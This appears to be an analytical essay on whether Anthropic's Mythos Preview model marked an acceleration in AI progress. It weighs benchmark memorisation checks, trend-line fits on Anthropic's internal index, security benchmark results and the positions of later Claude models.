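Anthropic found signs that its models had memorised some SWE-bench solutions. In one case Mythos Preview worked out its own solution, tested it, and then reproduced functions from the official one. To measure the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every submitted solution with the official one and estimate the probability of memorisation. It then removed every problem on which any model was suspected of memorisation and recalculated the scores.

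At the main setting, this removed 8–15% of each benchmark and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro, so most of the lead remained. Anthropic also noticed that the older models' scores fell as it put the suspicious problems back, while Mythos Preview's held steady. This suggests that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder ones. The check can't correct for the faulty tasks that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Pro.

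Most of CharXiv's questions and answers were in the training data. Anthropic altered 100 items, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorised answers probably contributed little. Anthropic dropped another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and equivalent questions were hard to write.

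The USAMO gives cleaner evidence of generalisation, because the contest took place after Anthropic's training data cutoff. An outside tester also gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would probably need several days to a week to find the same four. The tester cautioned that this problem was unusually well defined and easy to check.

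These results show that Mythos Preview could handle new problems better than its predecessor, but not that it generalised better than its higher scores on ordinary tasks would predict. Showing that would require scores on both ordinary and altered tasks from enough models to fit a line, and the altered CharXiv test didn't include Opus 4.6.

### Anthropic's trend line

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes three steps for detecting faster AI progress: measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and decide whether a new model breaks it. Anthropic had already tried something similar with Mythos Preview, and the last step proved difficult.

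The AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its record-setting models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic tried each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

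With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Moving the break to Opus 4.6, only ten weeks later, raised the rate after the break to 67.4. A one-off jump would make the two estimates differ in this way. In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend line for its earlier models, and that line rose by 13.6 points a year. The jump was therefore equal to about five months of progress at that rate.

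Suppose the earlier models lay exactly on that line. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the line would add 2.3 points and the jump 5.8, for a total of 8.1 points in two months. That is 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old rate. The ratio is 2.2 when measured from Opus 4.5 and 1.4 when measured over a full year, because the same 5.8 points are spread over a longer period. If the rate had changed, the ratio would be about the same for any period after the change. But in April only one model lay above the line, so nobody could tell a level shift from a slope change.

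The score for Mythos Preview was also imprecise. Most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy to measure its ability precisely. In June, Anthropic gave its best score as 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. That interval covers only the effect of dropping a random fifth of the benchmarks. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down the model's strengths.

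Anthropic attributed the gain to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. The company acknowledged that these accounts were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed.

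### Security benchmarks

Anthropic made its strongest claims about Mythos Preview's security capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

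The two intervals overlap, but Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview clearly better at exploiting known flaws in software. Some commentators had disagreed because evaluators had run several of the benchmarks on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April.

The difference was also hard to see on saturated tests. On CyberGym, Anthropic's card listed scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic later revised the second figure to 74%. Epoch AI estimated that missing information in the tasks limits the attainable score to 95% or less. The gap was much clearer on newer, harder benchmarks.

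Results on one benchmark can also jump because many of its tasks depend on the same skill. In Anthropic's browser test, Mythos Preview had 250 attempts, and nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, which the browser's developer had already fixed. Learning to exploit those two flaws was enough to raise the score a lot. When Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

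The evidence from practical use is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, reports of serious software flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked software library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget was less certain than the gain in exploiting them.

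### Three explanations and what followed

Mythos Preview could have been above the trend line of Anthropic's earlier models because it was a larger class of model, because of a research advance, or because progress had begun to speed up. These explanations predict different results for the models that came next.

The first evidence came nine days later, when Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported the release of the next Opus model, which was only about 1.0 points above the old line. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. In June, the company released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners.

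The table compares these models with Anthropic's old line and with Epoch AI's trend for all developers. The AECI distances for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are approximate because they come from extending the old line at 13.6 points a year.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Distance from Anthropic's old line | Score on Epoch's index | Distance from Epoch's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Used to fit the line | 155.0 | −2.2 |
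| Mythos Preview | 7 April | +5.8 | No score | Unknown |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | +1.0 | 155.9 | −3.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | On the line | 157.7 | −3.8 |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | +5.8 (Mythos 5) | 162.5 (Fable 5) | +0.5 (Fable 5) |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | +5.0 | 161.6 | −2.1 |

Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, but it should have been further above if Mythos Preview had been the start of faster progress. Anthropic took this as evidence against a compounding acceleration, and METR, which tested the model before release, found its own results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concluded more firmly that the jump was a one-time event that raised the whole trend line. In that card's recalculated scores, Mythos 5 had 159.5 points and Mythos 5.1 had 162.0,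 a gain of 2.5 points in 12 weeks, or about 11 a year, which is no faster than before.

METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't necessarily contradict this. Over a year, that speed-up implies 0.9 extra years of progress, and the jump at Mythos Preview was worth about 0.4 years. The jump would therefore account for nearly half of the extra progress, or most of it if the true ratio was 1.5, the lower end of METR's interval. Other gains would have to account for the rest.

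The evidence that Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model is indirect, because the card's account of training gives neither the model's size nor its training compute. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's position as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could make use of its extra size. Opus 4.8's position also supports this, as does *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), an independent test of 49 code-breaking tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 30 tasks, Opus 4.7 34 and Opus 4.8 36, while Mythos 5 solved 42, including four that no other Claude model solved. This lead is clear but small compared with the earlier rise from 9 for Sonnet 4.5 to 30 for Opus 4.6.

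Claude Opus 5 complicates the explanation. In July, Anthropic reported its AECI score as 162.1, statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3, and noted that it was the first Opus model above the trend. Unless Anthropic had made its Opus models much larger, extra size was no longer necessary for that level of performance. Anthropic still saw no further change in slope, but called the picture "not conclusive".

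A research advance could explain Opus 5 if Anthropic needed a few months to apply it to smaller models. Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, three months before Opus 4.8 came out. An advance that was easy to transfer would probably have raised Opus 4.8 above the line as well. The best explanation is therefore a combination of size and new methods, with the methods first improving performance in a larger model and later reaching the Opus series. The published evidence can't separate the effects of the two.

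The jump largely disappears when compared with the industry-wide trend. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch's index, against a trend value of 162.0 and a 90% prediction interval from 158.9 to 166.9. The Opus models had been 2 to 4 points below that trend, and Fable 5 brought Anthropic back to it. Mythos Preview was 2.4 points below Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index. If it was also 2.4 points below Fable 5 on Epoch's index, it would have scored about 160.1 in April, when the trend was 159.5. This estimate assumes that a point means about the same on both indexes.

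A critical size could also produce a jump in a larger model while smaller ones stay on the trend line. But Opus 5 then reached the same level, so any critical size would have to depend on the training method. Testing that possibility would take a controlled experiment like the one described earlier.

### The tests together

| Test | Result for Mythos Preview | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | One continuous score followed its earlier trend, and two improved faster than before | Token probabilities, accuracy at each step, and results from more earlier models |
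| Benchmark and test conditions | Longer time limits didn't close the gap with GPT-5.4, but better software put Opus 4.6 ahead on one task | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview compared over a range of equal budgets |
| Leaks and new tasks | Memorisation explains little of the coding gain, and the model did very well on a new olympiad | Ordinary and altered scores from enough models to fit a line |
| Trend among Anthropic's models | A level shift of about 5.8 points, or five months of progress | Harder benchmarks, and public scores for the internal ones |
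| Trend among all developers | Fable 5 was 0.5 points above the line, well inside the prediction interval | A score for Mythos Preview itself |
| Trend on security benchmarks | About seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 | An unsaturated test of finding flaws on a fixed budget |
| Size, data and random seed | No published result | Model sizes, and repeated runs of one training method at several sizes |
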